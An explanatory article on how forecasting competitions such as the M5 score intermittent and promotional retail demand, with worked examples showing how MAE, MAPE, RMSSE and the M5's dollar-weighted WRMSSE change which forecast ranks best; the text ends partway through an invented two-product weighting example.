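# How forecasting competitions score intermittent and promotional demand, and how the choice of error measure changes the rankings

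## Intermittent demand, promotions and forecasting competitions

In a forecasting competition, many people predict the same numbers and an organiser scores the predictions against what happened. The best known are the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has run with various colleagues since the early 1980s. Retailers and stockkeepers read the results to find a method for forecasting how much of each product each shop will sell. Many of these sales records are mostly zeros, and others jump for a few days when the price drops. On such data, the choice of error measure, the formula that scores forecasts against actual sales, can decide which method wins.

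### How a competition works

The organisers start with a collection of time series, each a record of one quantity at regular intervals, such as the daily sales of one product in one shop. They give participants the earlier part of each series, the training data, to fit their methods to, and keep back the later part, the test period. The horizon is the number of periods ahead that a forecast reaches. In the M5 competition of 2020, which had a 28-day horizon, participants received more than five years of daily sales data from the American retailer Walmart and had to forecast sales for each day of the test period.

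After entries close, the organisers score each one on the test period, average the scores over all series and rank the entries. They also run standard benchmark methods to check whether an elaborate entry improves on something a firm could set up quickly. They hide the test period from entrants because a flexible method can reproduce past data almost perfectly and still forecast badly.

Most of the M competitions tested forecasts on a single hidden stretch of data. According to *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023), the M2 organisers, by contrast, sent out updated data and asked for new forecasts, and the M6 ran live, with twelve four-week rounds of forecasting share and fund prices that nobody yet knew. A live contest rules out any leak of the answers, but it takes a year and participants drop out. *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis,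 Fry and colleagues, 2021) lists the single test window among the M5's drawbacks, since one month may not represent the rest of the year.

| Competition | Year | Series | Data | Longest horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1982 | 1,001 | Economic, industrial and demographic series | 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months |
| M2 | 1993 | 29 | Company and macroeconomic series | 5 quarters or 15 months |
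| M3 | 2000 | 3,003 | As M1, plus finance | 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months |
| M4 | 2018 | 100,000 | As M3, plus weekly, daily and hourly series | From 48 hours to 6 years |
| M5 | 2020 | 42,840 | Daily unit sales at Walmart | 28 days |
| M6 | 2022–23 | 100 | 50 US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds | 4 weeks, twelve times |

The years given for M1 to M3 are publication years. Of the 42,840 series in M5, 30,490 each record the sales of one product in one store. The other 12,350 are sums of those series, up to the total sales of all ten stores.

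The M competitions grew out of a dispute over a 1979 study in which Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared forecasting methods on 111 series and found that simple methods did as well as sophisticated ones. Statisticians at the Royal Statistical Society attributed this result to the pair's lack of skill with the sophisticated methods. The statistician Rob Hyndman writes in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* that the two responded by letting anyone submit forecasts, which made the M1 the first true forecasting competition he knows of. Participation grew from seven people in the M1 to 8,229 in the M5.

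For four decades, forecasting competitions were of little use to shops or spare-parts stores. Hyndman points out that every value in the M1 and M3 data was positive. That let the organisers use percentage errors, which fail when actual sales are zero, but it excluded a great deal of real data. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) concluded that the existing competitions could not guide forecasts of demand with many zeros. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020), a study of contests on the data-science platform Kaggle, found that even the M3 and M4 would have represented real data better with more intermittent series.

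The M5 was the first M competition to include intermittent series and the first to supply explanatory variables on a large scale. These are other data that may help to predict sales, such as prices and a calendar of events. The M5's organisers, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), describe it in *The M5 Accuracy competition* as the first to supply any explanatory variables, but the 2021 survey by Makridakis, Fry and colleagues credits the M2, which had only 29 series, with them too.

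### Demand with many zeros

Demand is intermittent when occasional sales are separated by many periods with none. *Are Gradient Boosting Models Suitable for Intermittent Demand Forecasting?* (2026) puts the share of industrial stock items with such demand at 60%. The forecaster has to predict both when the next sale will come and how large it will be, and two statistics describe these difficulties.

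The average interval between demands, or ADI, is the number of periods divided by the number of periods with a sale. An ADI of 1 means that the product sells in every period. The squared coefficient of variation, or CV², is the variance of the positive amounts divided by the square of their mean. It is zero if every sale is the same size. The usual cut-offs, 1.32 for the ADI and 0.49 for CV², produce four classes. Theodorou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data*, used these classes to sort three retail datasets: the product-store series of the M5, those of Corporación Favorita (a grocery chain, with data from Ecuador), and the warehouse-level series of a Greek supermarket chain.

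| Class | ADI | CV² | M5 | Favorita | Greek chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | below 1.32 | below 0.49 | 6.76% | 23.07% | 10.58% |
| Erratic | below 1.32 | 0.49 or more | 2.88% | 20.65% | 18.10% |
| Intermittent | 1.32 or more | below 0.49 | 73.35% | 25.37% | 29.57% |
| Lumpy | 1.32 or more | 0.49 or more | 17.01% | 30.91% | 41.75% |

In this table, "intermittent" excludes lumpy demand. Elsewhere the word includes it, since lumpy demand is intermittent demand whose positive amounts also vary widely in size. About 90% of the M5's product-store series are intermittent in this wider sense.

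A short invented series shows how the sorting works. Suppose a shop sells these amounts of a product over 12 periods:

0, 2, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0

Four of the 12 periods have a sale, so the ADI is 12 / 4 = 3, well above 1.32. The positive amounts are 2, 3, 1 and 2. Their mean is 2 and their variance is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, so CV² is 0.5 / 2² = 0.125, well below 0.49. The series is therefore intermittent in the narrow sense.

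Adding up the periods in threes turns the series into 2, 3, 1, 2, with no zeros. The ADI falls to 1, CV² stays at 0.125, and the same product is now smooth. The class therefore depends on the length of the period, and a shop that orders every three days may not have an intermittent problem where a shop that orders daily does. Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, added up sales by month for 250 M5 products, chosen to favour the ones that sell least often, and only 57% were still intermittent or lumpy. In their data on spare parts for Britain's Royal Air Force, every series was intermittent or lumpy even by month.

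The cut-offs come from Syntetos, Boylan and Croston (2005), who objected in *On the categorization of demand patterns* to the habit among makers of stock-control software of defining classes first and assigning methods to them afterwards. They worked out in theory where each of three forecasting methods has the smallest mean squared error, drew the boundaries there, and tested the result on 3,000 series from the car industry. Using another error measure or comparing other methods could therefore move the boundaries. Li, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations*, note that Kostenko and Hyndman had already proposed a simpler and more accurate rule in 2006. The classes are a convenient description of the data, and a series with an ADI of 1.31 hardly differs from one at 1.33.

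### Promotions

Promotional demand is sales that move with price cuts, advertising or special events, usually in short spikes. Unlike the next sale of an intermittent product, a promotion has a known date, because the retailer chooses it. The forecaster must instead estimate the size of the jump in sales from few past promotions.

Suppose a price cut had raised sales in period 5 of the invented series from 3 units to 11. The positive amounts would then be 2, 11, 1 and 2, with a mean of 4 and a variance of 16.5. CV² would rise from 0.125 to 1.03, making the series lumpy, and average sales per period would double from 0.67 to 1.33. A method that uses only past sales would probably forecast too much for the ordinary periods that follow and too little for the next promotion. A method that also uses the promotion calendar can separate promotional periods from ordinary ones, but it still has only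 one promotion to learn from.

The class shares in the table are consistent with this. Walmart keeps its prices consistently low, while Favorita and the Greek chain use discounts to drive sales. Series with widely varying amounts (erratic and lumpy together) make up about 20% of the Walmart data in the M5, against 52% and 60% for the other two. The three datasets also differ in country, products and period, so promotions may not be the only reason for the gap.

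Promotions are more useful to forecasters than most explanatory variables because they are known in advance. Temperature helps predict electricity use, but next week's temperature must itself be forecast, and in past energy competitions temperature data helped mainly at short horizons. In a tourism competition, explanatory variables improved only the forecasts for one period ahead. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues contrast these cases with promotions, holidays and events such as the Super Bowl, whose dates forecasters already know.

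### One number or a range of outcomes

A point forecast is a single number for one period, while a forecast distribution gives a probability to every possible outcome. If we know nothing about the product beyond the first version of the invented series, a reasonable distribution for the next period is 8/12 for no sale, 1/12 for one unit, 2/12 for two and 1/12 for three.

That one distribution supports several point forecasts. Its mean is 0.67 and its median, the middle value, is 0. A shopkeeper who wants enough stock to meet demand in eleven periods out of twelve needs 2 units. All of these forecasts are valid, so participants asked for a single number can't know which to submit unless the competition names its error measure.

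Later competitions asked for more than a point forecast. The M4 added an interval around each point forecast, and the M5 had a separate track in which participants forecast nine quantiles. A quantile is the level that sales stay at or below with a stated probability.

### Statistical and machine learning methods

Competition reports usually divide methods into statistical and machine learning methods. A statistical method uses a prescribed formula, usually fitted to one series at a time. The standard example is exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. A machine learning method, such as a neural network or a large set of decision trees, learns patterns from data with few assumptions about their form.

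This distinction often gets mixed up with whether a model is global, meaning that the forecaster trains one model on many series together. The M5 organisers call this cross-learning. It suits rare events well because a model can learn a lot about promotions from thousands of products, even if each product has had only one. Most global models in the competitions use machine learning, so when one of them wins it is hard to tell whether it won because the model is flexible or because the data were pooled.

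People disagree about where to draw the line between statistical and machine learning methods because many good entries mix both. Slawek Smyl's winning entry in the M4 combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. The runner-up averaged the forecasts of mostly statistical methods and used a machine learning algorithm to choose the weights. Li and colleagues apply the same idea to intermittent demand, using boosted trees to weight forecasts that come from formulas, so it is unclear whether theirs counts as a machine learning method.

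All six M4 entries that used only machine learning finished behind a plain average of three exponential smoothing methods. Yet the M5 organisers cite the M4 as evidence that complex machine learning methods can be significantly more accurate, which holds only if hybrid methods count as machine learning. Others have added categories. Chin and colleagues divide 38 methods into eight classes, one of which contains a single hybrid. The M5 entries are harder to classify because privacy rules kept the organisers from learning what most of the 5,507 teams had used. They could classify only the winners and a few volunteers.

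### Different measures, different winners

The M1 found that the ranking of the methods varies with the accuracy measure, according to the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center's page *M1 competition*. The statistician Paul Newbold objected the following year that no single competition could settle so complex an issue. The organisers of the M competitions did not settle on one measure. The first three competitions reported several, the M4 averaged two, and the M5 introduced a new one.

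With intermittent demand, changing the measure can partly reverse the ranking of methods. Chin and colleagues scored their 38 methods on a real spare-parts contract, once by forecast accuracy and once by the share of 20,330 customer orders that the operator could have filled completely with stock levels set from each method's forecasts. The correlation between the two rankings was -0.555, where 1 means the same order and -1 the exact opposite. The more accurate methods tended to result in fewer filled orders, partly because methods that forecast too much led to higher stock levels.

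That operator's contract determines which ranking counts, but the M5 had no equivalent. Its organisers write that they weighted all levels of the company's sales equally because the competition did not focus on any particular decision. The purpose of the forecasts therefore gives no grounds for rejecting another measure or other weights. If two reasonable scoring rules produce different winners, it is unclear what a competition has shown.

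## How the error measure decides which forecast is best

Most error measures give the same best forecast when a product's sales spread evenly above and below their average. When a product sells nothing on most days, the best forecast depends on the measure, and under several common ones it is zero units every day.

### Seven measures and their treatment of zeros

In the formulas below, y is the actual sales in a period, f is the forecast, and abs() is the absolute value. Means and sums are over the test period unless marked as covering the training data.

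| Measure | Formula | When actual sales are zero |
|---|---|---|
| MAE (mean absolute error) | mean of abs(y − f) | The error equals the forecast |
| MSE (mean squared error) and its root, RMSE | MSE = mean of (y − f)²; RMSE = √MSE | The squared error equals the squared forecast |
| MAPE (mean absolute percentage error) | mean of 100 × abs(y − f) / y | Division by zero, so no score exists |
| sMAPE (symmetric MAPE) | mean of 200 × abs(y − f) / (y + f) | 200% for any positive forecast, 0/0 for a forecast of zero |
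| WAPE (weighted absolute percentage error) | sum of abs(y − f) / sum of y | No problem, unless all sales in the test period are zero |
| MASE (mean absolute scaled error) | MAE / mean of abs(change in sales from one period to the next) in the training data | No problem, unless past sales never changed |
| RMSSE (root mean squared scaled error) | √(MSE / mean of (change in sales from one period to the next)² in the training data) | No problem, unless past sales never changed |

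MAE, MSE and RMSE depend on how much a product sells. The textbook chapter *Error measures* gives the example of an MAE of 15 units, which is excellent for a product that sells about 2,000 and poor for one that sells 30. If a contest averaged raw errors across a shop, the fast-selling products would determine the result. The other five measures divide the error by another quantity to make products comparable.

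MAPE divides each error by that period's sales. It is popular with firms. In three surveys published between 1995 and 2007 and collected in Tilmann Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011), 44% to 52% of respondents used the absolute percentage error and 6% to 10% used the squared error. On a day without sales, MAPE can't be calculated because it would require dividing by zero. Some software leaves such days out, so a forecast of 1,000 units for a day without sales worsens the score no more than a forecast of 100.

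sMAPE, which the organisers of the M3 and M4 used, divides by the average of the forecast and the sales. This avoids most divisions by zero, but any positive forecast for a day without sales scores 200%, whether it was 0.01 units or 100. If the forecast is zero too, the formula gives 0/0. As *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical forecasting system, points out, someone has to decide what that counts as.

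WAPE, also written wMAPE, divides the total absolute error by total sales, so a few periods with zero sales don't make it undefined. Organisers can pool all products into one WAPE or compute one per product and average the results, and the two versions can rank methods differently. Big sellers dominate the pooled version, while the averaged version is undefined if any product sells nothing in the test period.

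Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE to avoid these problems in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006). They tried the older measures on three real series, including monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers, and got many infinite or undefined values. Only MASE worked on all three. It divides the forecast's errors by the average absolute error, on the training data, of the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value. For seasonal data, forecasters often use the value from one season earlier instead. RMSSE scales squared errors in the same way.

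Authors also use the name MASE for other formulas. For their MASE, Chin and colleagues divide by the error of a three-month average on the test period, and leave the forecast error unscaled where that average was exactly right. When they averaged this score over products, a weighted moving average ranked first of their 38 methods. When they pooled the errors instead, on a slightly larger set of parts, the pretrained forecaster TimesFM did best.

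### One product, two forecasts

Suppose a product's daily sales are independent from one day to the next and have these probabilities:

| Units sold | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The mean is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.9 units. The median is 0, because more than half of the days have no sales. A forecaster who knows these probabilities only has to choose which number to submit. The next table compares the long-run scores of forecasting 0 every day and forecasting 0.9 every day.

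| Measure | Always 0 | Always 0.9 | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.90 | 1.08 | 0 |
| WAPE | 100% | 120% | 0 |
| MASE | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0 |
| sMAPE (counting 0/0 as 0) | 80% | 144% | 0 |
| RMSE | 1.76 | 1.51 | 0.9 |
| RMSSE | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.9 |

The MAE of the zero forecast is average sales, 0.9. The forecast of 0.9 misses by 0.9 on the days without sales and by 0.1, 1.1 and 4.1 on the others, so its MAE is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 4.1 = 1.08. For MASE we divide both MAEs by 1.34, the average absolute difference between the sales of two successive days. For RMSSE we divide the RMSEs by 2.14, the root mean square of those differences.

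The sMAPE result depends on the convention for 0/0, which arises on days when both the forecast and sales are zero. If the organisers drop those days instead of counting them as perfect forecasts, the zero forecast is scored only on days with sales and gets 200%. The forecast of 0.9 still scores 144% and now wins.

MAPE is missing from the table because it is undefined on days without sales. If we drop those days, as some software does, the zero forecast scores 100% and the forecast of 0.9 scores 39%. The best forecast would be 1 unit, even if the product sold on only one day in a hundred, because the days without sales don't count.

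### Why squared error leads to the mean and absolute error to the median

The squared error of a constant forecast f splits into two parts:

MSE = variance of sales + (mean of sales − f)²

The variance is the same for every forecaster, so the forecast closest to the mean has the lowest MSE. In the example, the variance is 2.29. The forecast of 0.9 equals the mean, so its MSE is also 2.29, while the zero forecast has an MSE of 2.29 + 0.81 = 3.10. The table shows the square roots of these, 1.51 and 1.76.

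For absolute error, the best forecast is the median, because raising the forecast lowers the MAE only while sales exceed it on more than half of the days. If we raise the forecast from 0 to 0.1, the error grows by 0.1 on the 60% of days without sales and shrinks by 0.1 on the other 40%, so the average error grows by 0.02. Raising it from 0 to 0.9 adds 0.18, which takes the MAE from 0.90 to 1.08.

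A forecast of zero therefore has the lowest MAE whenever a product sells on fewer than half of the days (an average interval between demands above 2), however large the sales are. If the example product sold 500 units on its best days instead of 5, its mean would be 50.4, but zero would still have the lowest MAE.

Kolassa (2016), in *Assessing predictive count data distributions*, considers three products whose sales follow the Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, with means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units. A forecast of zero has the lowest expected MAE for all three, as it does for any Poisson mean up to about 0.69. He adds that MASE and WAPE are only MAE divided by a number. The forecaster cannot influence that number, so dividing by it doesn't change which forecast is best. MASE solved the problem of undefined scores, but the zero forecast still scores best on it for these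 products.

*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) generates artificial series in which a product sells in 30% of periods, about five units at a time. The median of such a series is zero, so a forecast of zero has the lowest expected error under MASE, the study's main measure. Google's pretrained TimesFM-3, whose forecast is the median of its predicted distribution, showed no advantage on these series over simple benchmarks built from past sales.

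To minimise the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), a forecaster has to weight each possible outcome by one divided by its size and take the median, which usually means forecasting low. *Error measures* demonstrates this with a fair die, whose average roll is 3.5. Forecasting 3.5 every time gives an expected MAPE of 71%, forecasting 3 gives 61%, and forecasting 2 gives 52%.

### Telling forecasters what to aim for

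Gneiting showed that a mismatch between forecast and error measure can badly mislead. He simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value and three forecasters. The "statistician" knew the process and forecast its true mean for each day, the "optimist" always forecast 5, and the "pessimist" always forecast 0.05.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 |
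| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 |

The pessimist, who used no information, narrowly won on absolute error and also won on absolute percentage error. The optimist won when Gneiting divided the error by the forecast instead of the outcome. Once the statistician knew the measure in advance and could adapt her forecasts to it, her absolute error fell to 0.86 and she beat both. Gneiting concluded that organisers must either announce the measure beforehand or name the quantity they want forecast, such as the mean or a particular quantile, and score it with a measure that suits it.

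Machine learning methods add a complication because each is trained to minimise an error that the programmer chooses, called the loss function. A model trained on absolute error will produce medians. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, criticise studies that rank methods by MAE after training their own new method on absolute error and all its rivals on squared error. On intermittent demand, such a comparison could favour the new method even if it had learned nothing its rivals had not.

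Announcing the measure makes a contest fair, but if the measure is MAE and most products sell on fewer than half of days, it also gives forecasters a reason to submit zeros. Those forecasts would be useless for deciding how much to stock, so an organiser who wants useful ones has to change the measure.

### Adding a penalty for bias

The VN1 contest of 2024, on weekly sales of about 15,000 combinations of product and location, kept absolute errors and added a penalty. Its organiser, Nicolas Vandeput, gives the formula in Foresight (2025), a journal for forecasting practitioners:

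score = sum of abs(f − y) / sum of y + abs(sum of (f − y)) / sum of y

The first term is the pooled WAPE. The second term is the overall bias as a share of sales. It adds the errors before removing the sign, so forecasts that are too high in one week offset forecasts that are too low in another. Vandeput uses the same score with his consulting clients and considers it a good compromise between simplicity and business value.

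In the worked example, the zero forecast misses all sales, so its WAPE and bias are both 1.0 and its score is 2.0. The forecast of 0.9 has a WAPE of 1.2 and no bias in the long run, so it scores 1.2. For a single product with a constant forecast, the mean always has the lowest score under this formula, because moving the forecast one unit away from the mean in either direction adds one unit to the average bias and reduces the average absolute error by less than one unit, if at all.

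The contest pooled the bias over all products, so a forecast that is too low for one product can be offset by one that is too high for another. Suppose the shop also sells a second product, 8 units on half of the days and 12 on the other half. Its mean is 10, and any forecast between 8 and 12 has the same average absolute error of 2. A forecaster who submits the two means, 0.9 and 10, scores (1.08 + 2) / 10.9 = 0.283. One who submits 0 for the first product and 10.9 for the second also has no overall bias, and scores (0.90 + 2) / 10.9 = 0.266, so the zero forecast again gets the better score. *Phorecaster365* reports bias separately for each series for this reason.

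Patrick Bower argues in the same issue of *Foresight* that company forecasters rarely exploit the asymmetry of a measure and that other pressures influence them much more. That may well be true of people who adjust forecasts by hand. But a contest entrant who tries several models and keeps the one with the best score on past data will drift towards whatever the measure favours, even without intending to.

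### The zero forecast on real spare parts

Teunter and Duncan (2006), in *Forecasting intermittent demand*, compared a forecast of zero for every month with a 12-month moving average, exponential smoothing, Croston's method (which estimates the size of demands and the interval between them separately) and two of its variants. They used monthly demand from 1997 to 2002 for 5,000 spare parts of Britain's Royal Air Force, such as valves, screws and cables. On average, a part had one demand a year, for 16 units.

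The zero forecast had the lowest MAE (1.58, against 2.90 to 4.21 for the other methods) and the lowest RMSE (5.86, against 6.00 to 6.78). But when Teunter and Duncan used the forecasts to set stock levels, the zero forecast gave the worst service. They concluded that errors per period are the wrong way to judge forecasts of intermittent demand.

The MAE result is what the theory predicts. The paper explains it with a part that has no demand in nine months out of ten and a demand of 10 units in the tenth. Forecasting zero gives an MAE of 1.0, while forecasting the correct mean of 1 gives 1.8. The paper claims that the same argument applies to squared errors to a lesser extent, but it does not apply in this example, where forecasting zero gives an MSE of 10 and forecasting 1 gives 9.

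Zero probably also won on RMSE because the forecasters did not know the mean and had to estimate it from a handful of demands. They used exponential smoothing with a constant of 0.15, which gives the latest month a weight of 15%, so the forecast jumps after every demand and then decays. If demand is independent from month to month, the average squared distance between this forecast and the true mean is about 8% of the variance of demand. For a part with a demand for exactly 16 units in one month out of twelve, on average, the mean is 1.33 units a month and the variance is 19.6. The squared distance from the mean is then 1.78 for the zero forecast and about 1.6 for smoothing, so smoothing narrowly beats zero. If the size of the demands varies so much that its standard deviation equals its mean, the variance roughly doubles and the figure for smoothing rises to about 3.3, so zero wins.

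The RMSE result is therefore weaker evidence against the measure than Teunter and Duncan suggest. The true mean still has a lower expected squared error than zero, but a forecast based on four demands in four years may be further from the true mean than zero is. A contest that uses RMSE or RMSSE on very sparse series can rank the zero forecast above serious methods, which makes it worth including as a benchmark.

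### Scoring against the mean of the process

In *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, Prestwich and his co-authors instead replace the actual sales in each formula with the mean of the random process that generated them. In the worked example, a forecast of 0.9 would then have an error of zero every day, whatever the product sold, and the zero forecast would have an error of 0.9. This works for every measure in the table above and removes nearly all divisions by zero, because the mean is positive for any product that sells at all.

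To compare measures, they assumed that Croston's method is better than exponential smoothing, and that both are better than a forecast of zero. They counted any measure that produced another order as a failure. The next table shows some of their results for artificial series in which demand occurs in 20% of periods and is nearly always for one unit.

| Measure | Croston's method | Exponential smoothing | Always zero |
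|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.318 | 0.321 | 0.201 |
| MSE | 0.163 | 0.169 | 0.202 |
| MAE against the process mean | 0.032 | 0.074 | 0.201 |
| MSE against the process mean | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.041 |

MAE fails their test and MSE passes it. In each column, the ordinary MSE is about 0.161 higher than the mean-based MSE in the last row, which is the variance of the series apart from small sampling differences. Because this amount is the same for every forecaster, removing it leaves the ranking unchanged and makes the differences between forecasters easier to see.

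On real data nobody knows the mean of the process, so the paper suggests estimating it with a moving average of past and future sales, a regression, or the average of the whole series. The score then depends on that estimate. Over a 28-day test period, the average sales of the example product would typically miss the true mean of 0.9 by about 0.29 units, so forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 would be hard to tell apart. A longer window gives a steadier estimate but smooths out real changes, which is a serious problem with promotions. If a two-day price cut lifts sales from 3 units to 11, a moving average over several weeks flattens the jump, and a correct forecast of 11 gets a large error.

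Another of the paper's experiments shows the same weakness on artificial data. Daily sales are always 0 or 1 and come in streaks, with a 70% chance of a sale after a day with one and 30% after a day without. MSE ranked exponential smoothing (0.245) above Croston's method (0.264), which the paper counts as an error of the measure. But following the streaks, as smoothing does, helps to predict the next day. A forecaster who knew the process would forecast 0.7 after a day with a sale and 0.3 otherwise, and reach an MSE of 0.21, the lowest possible. Measured against the long-run mean of 0.5, as in the paper, that forecaster's squared error would be 0.04, worse than both Croston's method (0.013) and smoothing (0.028). Scoring against the mean for each day, given the days before, would avoid this, but that mean is what the forecasters are trying to find.

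The assumed order of the three methods is also open to dispute. The paper justifies this order by practitioners' long preference for Croston's method, but acknowledges that some researchers will disagree. Competitions exist to find out which method is better, so a measure chosen because it confirms a known ranking is of limited use to them.

### What happens when RMSSE is averaged over products

RMSSE seems to combine the benefits of squared error with a scale that makes products comparable, and the M5 organisers based their measure on it. For one product and one test period, it rewards forecasting the mean. The square root changes the score but not the order of the forecasts, as *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) explains for RMSE and MSE.

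A competition, however, takes a square root for each product and then averages the roots. According to *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), the mean is the best forecast under weighted sums of squared errors and under increasing functions of such sums. An average of square roots is neither, so this result does not apply to it.

The square root has the clearest effect when the test period is a single day. The root of one squared error is the absolute error, so RMSSE becomes a scaled absolute error, and in the worked example a forecast of zero would score best. The effect shrinks quickly with more days. For thousands of products like the one in the example and a 28-day test period, the best constant forecast is about 0.84 instead of 0.9, because taking the root gives less weight to test periods with unusually many large sales.

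*Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026) proves a related result for a score common in hydrology, which divides the squared error by the spread of the test data. When that score is averaged over many series, the best forecast is a weighted mean that gives more weight to outcomes with a small spread. RMSSE takes its scale from the training data, so the proof does not apply directly, but it shows that averaging scaled scores can unintentionally shift the forecast that scores best. In the example the shift is 0.06 units, which is small next to a typical error of 1.5. It would be larger with a shorter test period or with rarer and bigger sales.

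### The case for absolute errors

The MSE can depend heavily on a few days with large errors. In the example, the 10% of days with 5 sales account for 73% of the MSE of the 0.9 forecast. *Error measures* shows how a single unusually high value can reverse a ranking. In its example, actual sales alternate between 10 and 12 for ten months. Forecast A is always 11, while forecast B follows the pattern but is always half a unit too low. B has the lower MAE (0.5 against 1.0) and the lower MSE (0.25 against 1.0). If sales in one month were 20 instead of 10, B would still have the lower MAE (1.5 against 1.8), but A would have the lower MSE (9 against 11.25).

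Absolute error is less sensitive to outliers, so it ranks the forecasts more sensibly if the 20 is a typing error or a one-off bulk order. If the 20 comes from a promotion, however, the retailer may care about that month more than all the others. Outliers in promotional demand often matter in this way, and robustness to them is then not an advantage.

The median is the right forecast for some decisions. Messner et al. (2020), writing about wind power, recommend MAE when the cost of an error is directly proportional to its size. Suppose the example product is a fresh cake that the shop must throw away in the evening, and that an unsold cake costs as much as a missed sale. If the shop stocks no cakes, it misses an average of 0.9 sales a day. If it stocks one each day, it throws away an average of 0.6 cakes and misses 0.5 sales, a total of 1.1. The shop should therefore not stock the cake, and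 the zero forecast is correct.

Davydenko and Goodwin (2021) argue in *Assessing point forecast bias across multiple time series* that if sales are skewed and costs are proportional to the error, bias should mean the forecast's distance from the median. By that standard the zero forecast is unbiased, and a penalty like VN1's would push forecasters away from the best decision. Kolassa takes the opposite view for point forecasts in retail and recommends MSE or a scaled RMSE, with the bias reported alongside any measure of the MAE family.

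Their disagreement is about costs, and a missed sale costing the same as an unsold cake is a special case. If an unsold cake costs 1 and a missed sale costs 2, stocking none costs 1.8 a day on average, stocking one costs 1.6 and stocking two costs 2.0. The shop should bake one cake, which is a quantile of the forecast distribution above the median of 0 and also differs from the mean of 0.9.

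## How the M5 competition was scored

The M5 organisers wanted forecasts of average sales, so they used squared errors in their score. They combined the errors on tens of thousands of series, from one product in one shop to the sales of the whole company, into a single number using weights based on dollar sales. These weights can reverse a ranking even when the error measure stays the same.

### From 30,490 forecasts to 42,840

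Walmart supplied the daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten stores, four of them in California and three each in Texas and Wisconsin. The data cover the 1,969 days from 29 January 2011 to 19 June 2016, and the last 28 were the test period. The products fall into three categories (foods, household goods and hobbies) and seven departments.

The bottom level has 30,490 series, one for each of 3,049 products in each of ten stores. The organisers added these up in eleven ways, by place, by type of product or by both. The last column of the table shows how much an average series at each level contributes to the final score.

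| Level | Sales added up by | Series | Share of the score per series, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole company | 1 | 8.33% |
| 2 | State | 3 | 2.78% |
| 3 | Store | 10 | 0.83% |
| 4 | Category | 3 | 2.78% |
| 5 | Department | 7 | 1.19% |
| 6 | State and category | 9 | 0.93% |
| 7 | State and department | 21 | 0.40% |
| 8 | Store and category | 30 | 0.28% |
| 9 | Store and department | 70 | 0.12% |
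| 10 | Product | 3,049 | 0.0027% |
| 11 | Product and state | 9,147 | 0.0009% |
| 12 | Product and store | 30,490 | 0.0003% |
| Total | | 42,840 | |

Participants submitted forecasts only for level 12, one number per series and day, or 853,720 in all. The organisers summed these to get the forecasts for the other eleven levels. This made every entry coherent, meaning that the forecasts for single products add up to those for departments, stores and the company. Otherwise, a team could have forecast 100 units for a department and only 90 for the products in it, and the store's orders would not have matched the company's plans.

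Teams could still forecast at any level. A team that trusted its forecast of total sales could split it among the products, but had to submit the resulting product forecasts. The organisers did not score a separate company-wide forecast.

### The score for one series

For each of the 42,840 series, the organisers calculated the RMSSE, which divides the squared errors of the 28 test days by the mean squared day-to-day change in sales in the training data.

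The organisers counted these changes only from the day a product first sold, because Walmart introduced many of the products after January 2011. Suppose the example product from the last section, which sells 0.9 units a day on average, had launched halfway through the data. Counting the zeros before its launch would have halved the denominator and raised the RMSSE of the best constant forecast from 0.71 to 1.00, although the forecast was no worse.

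One unusual day in the past can have the opposite effect. If a customer had once bought 500 units of this product in a day, the jump in sales and the drop the next day would raise the average squared change over 1,900 days from 4.6 to about 268. All later RMSSE scores for the product would be nearly eight times lower, so its forecast errors would hardly count.

### The weights

WRMSSE, the weighted root mean squared scaled error, is the weighted sum of these scores:

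WRMSSE = sum over all 42,840 series of (weight × RMSSE)

Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, write out the weight of a series as:

weight = 1/12 × (dollar sales of the series / dollar sales of the whole company)

Each series is weighted by its dollar sales (units sold times price) over the last 28 days of the training data. Every sale appears once at each level, so all twelve levels have the same total dollar sales and each gets one twelfth of the score. The single company-wide series therefore counts as much as all 30,490 bottom-level series together. Levels 1 to 9 contain only 154 series but account for three quarters of the score.

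An invented example shows what the dollar weights do. Product A is cheap and sells quickly, while product B is expensive and sells slowly.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold per day | 10 | 2 |
| Price | $1 | $20 |
| Dollar sales over 28 days | $280 | $1,120 |
| Root mean squared daily change | 5 units | 2 units |
| RMSE of forecaster 1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| RMSE of forecaster 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
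| RMSSE of forecaster 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| RMSSE of forecaster 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

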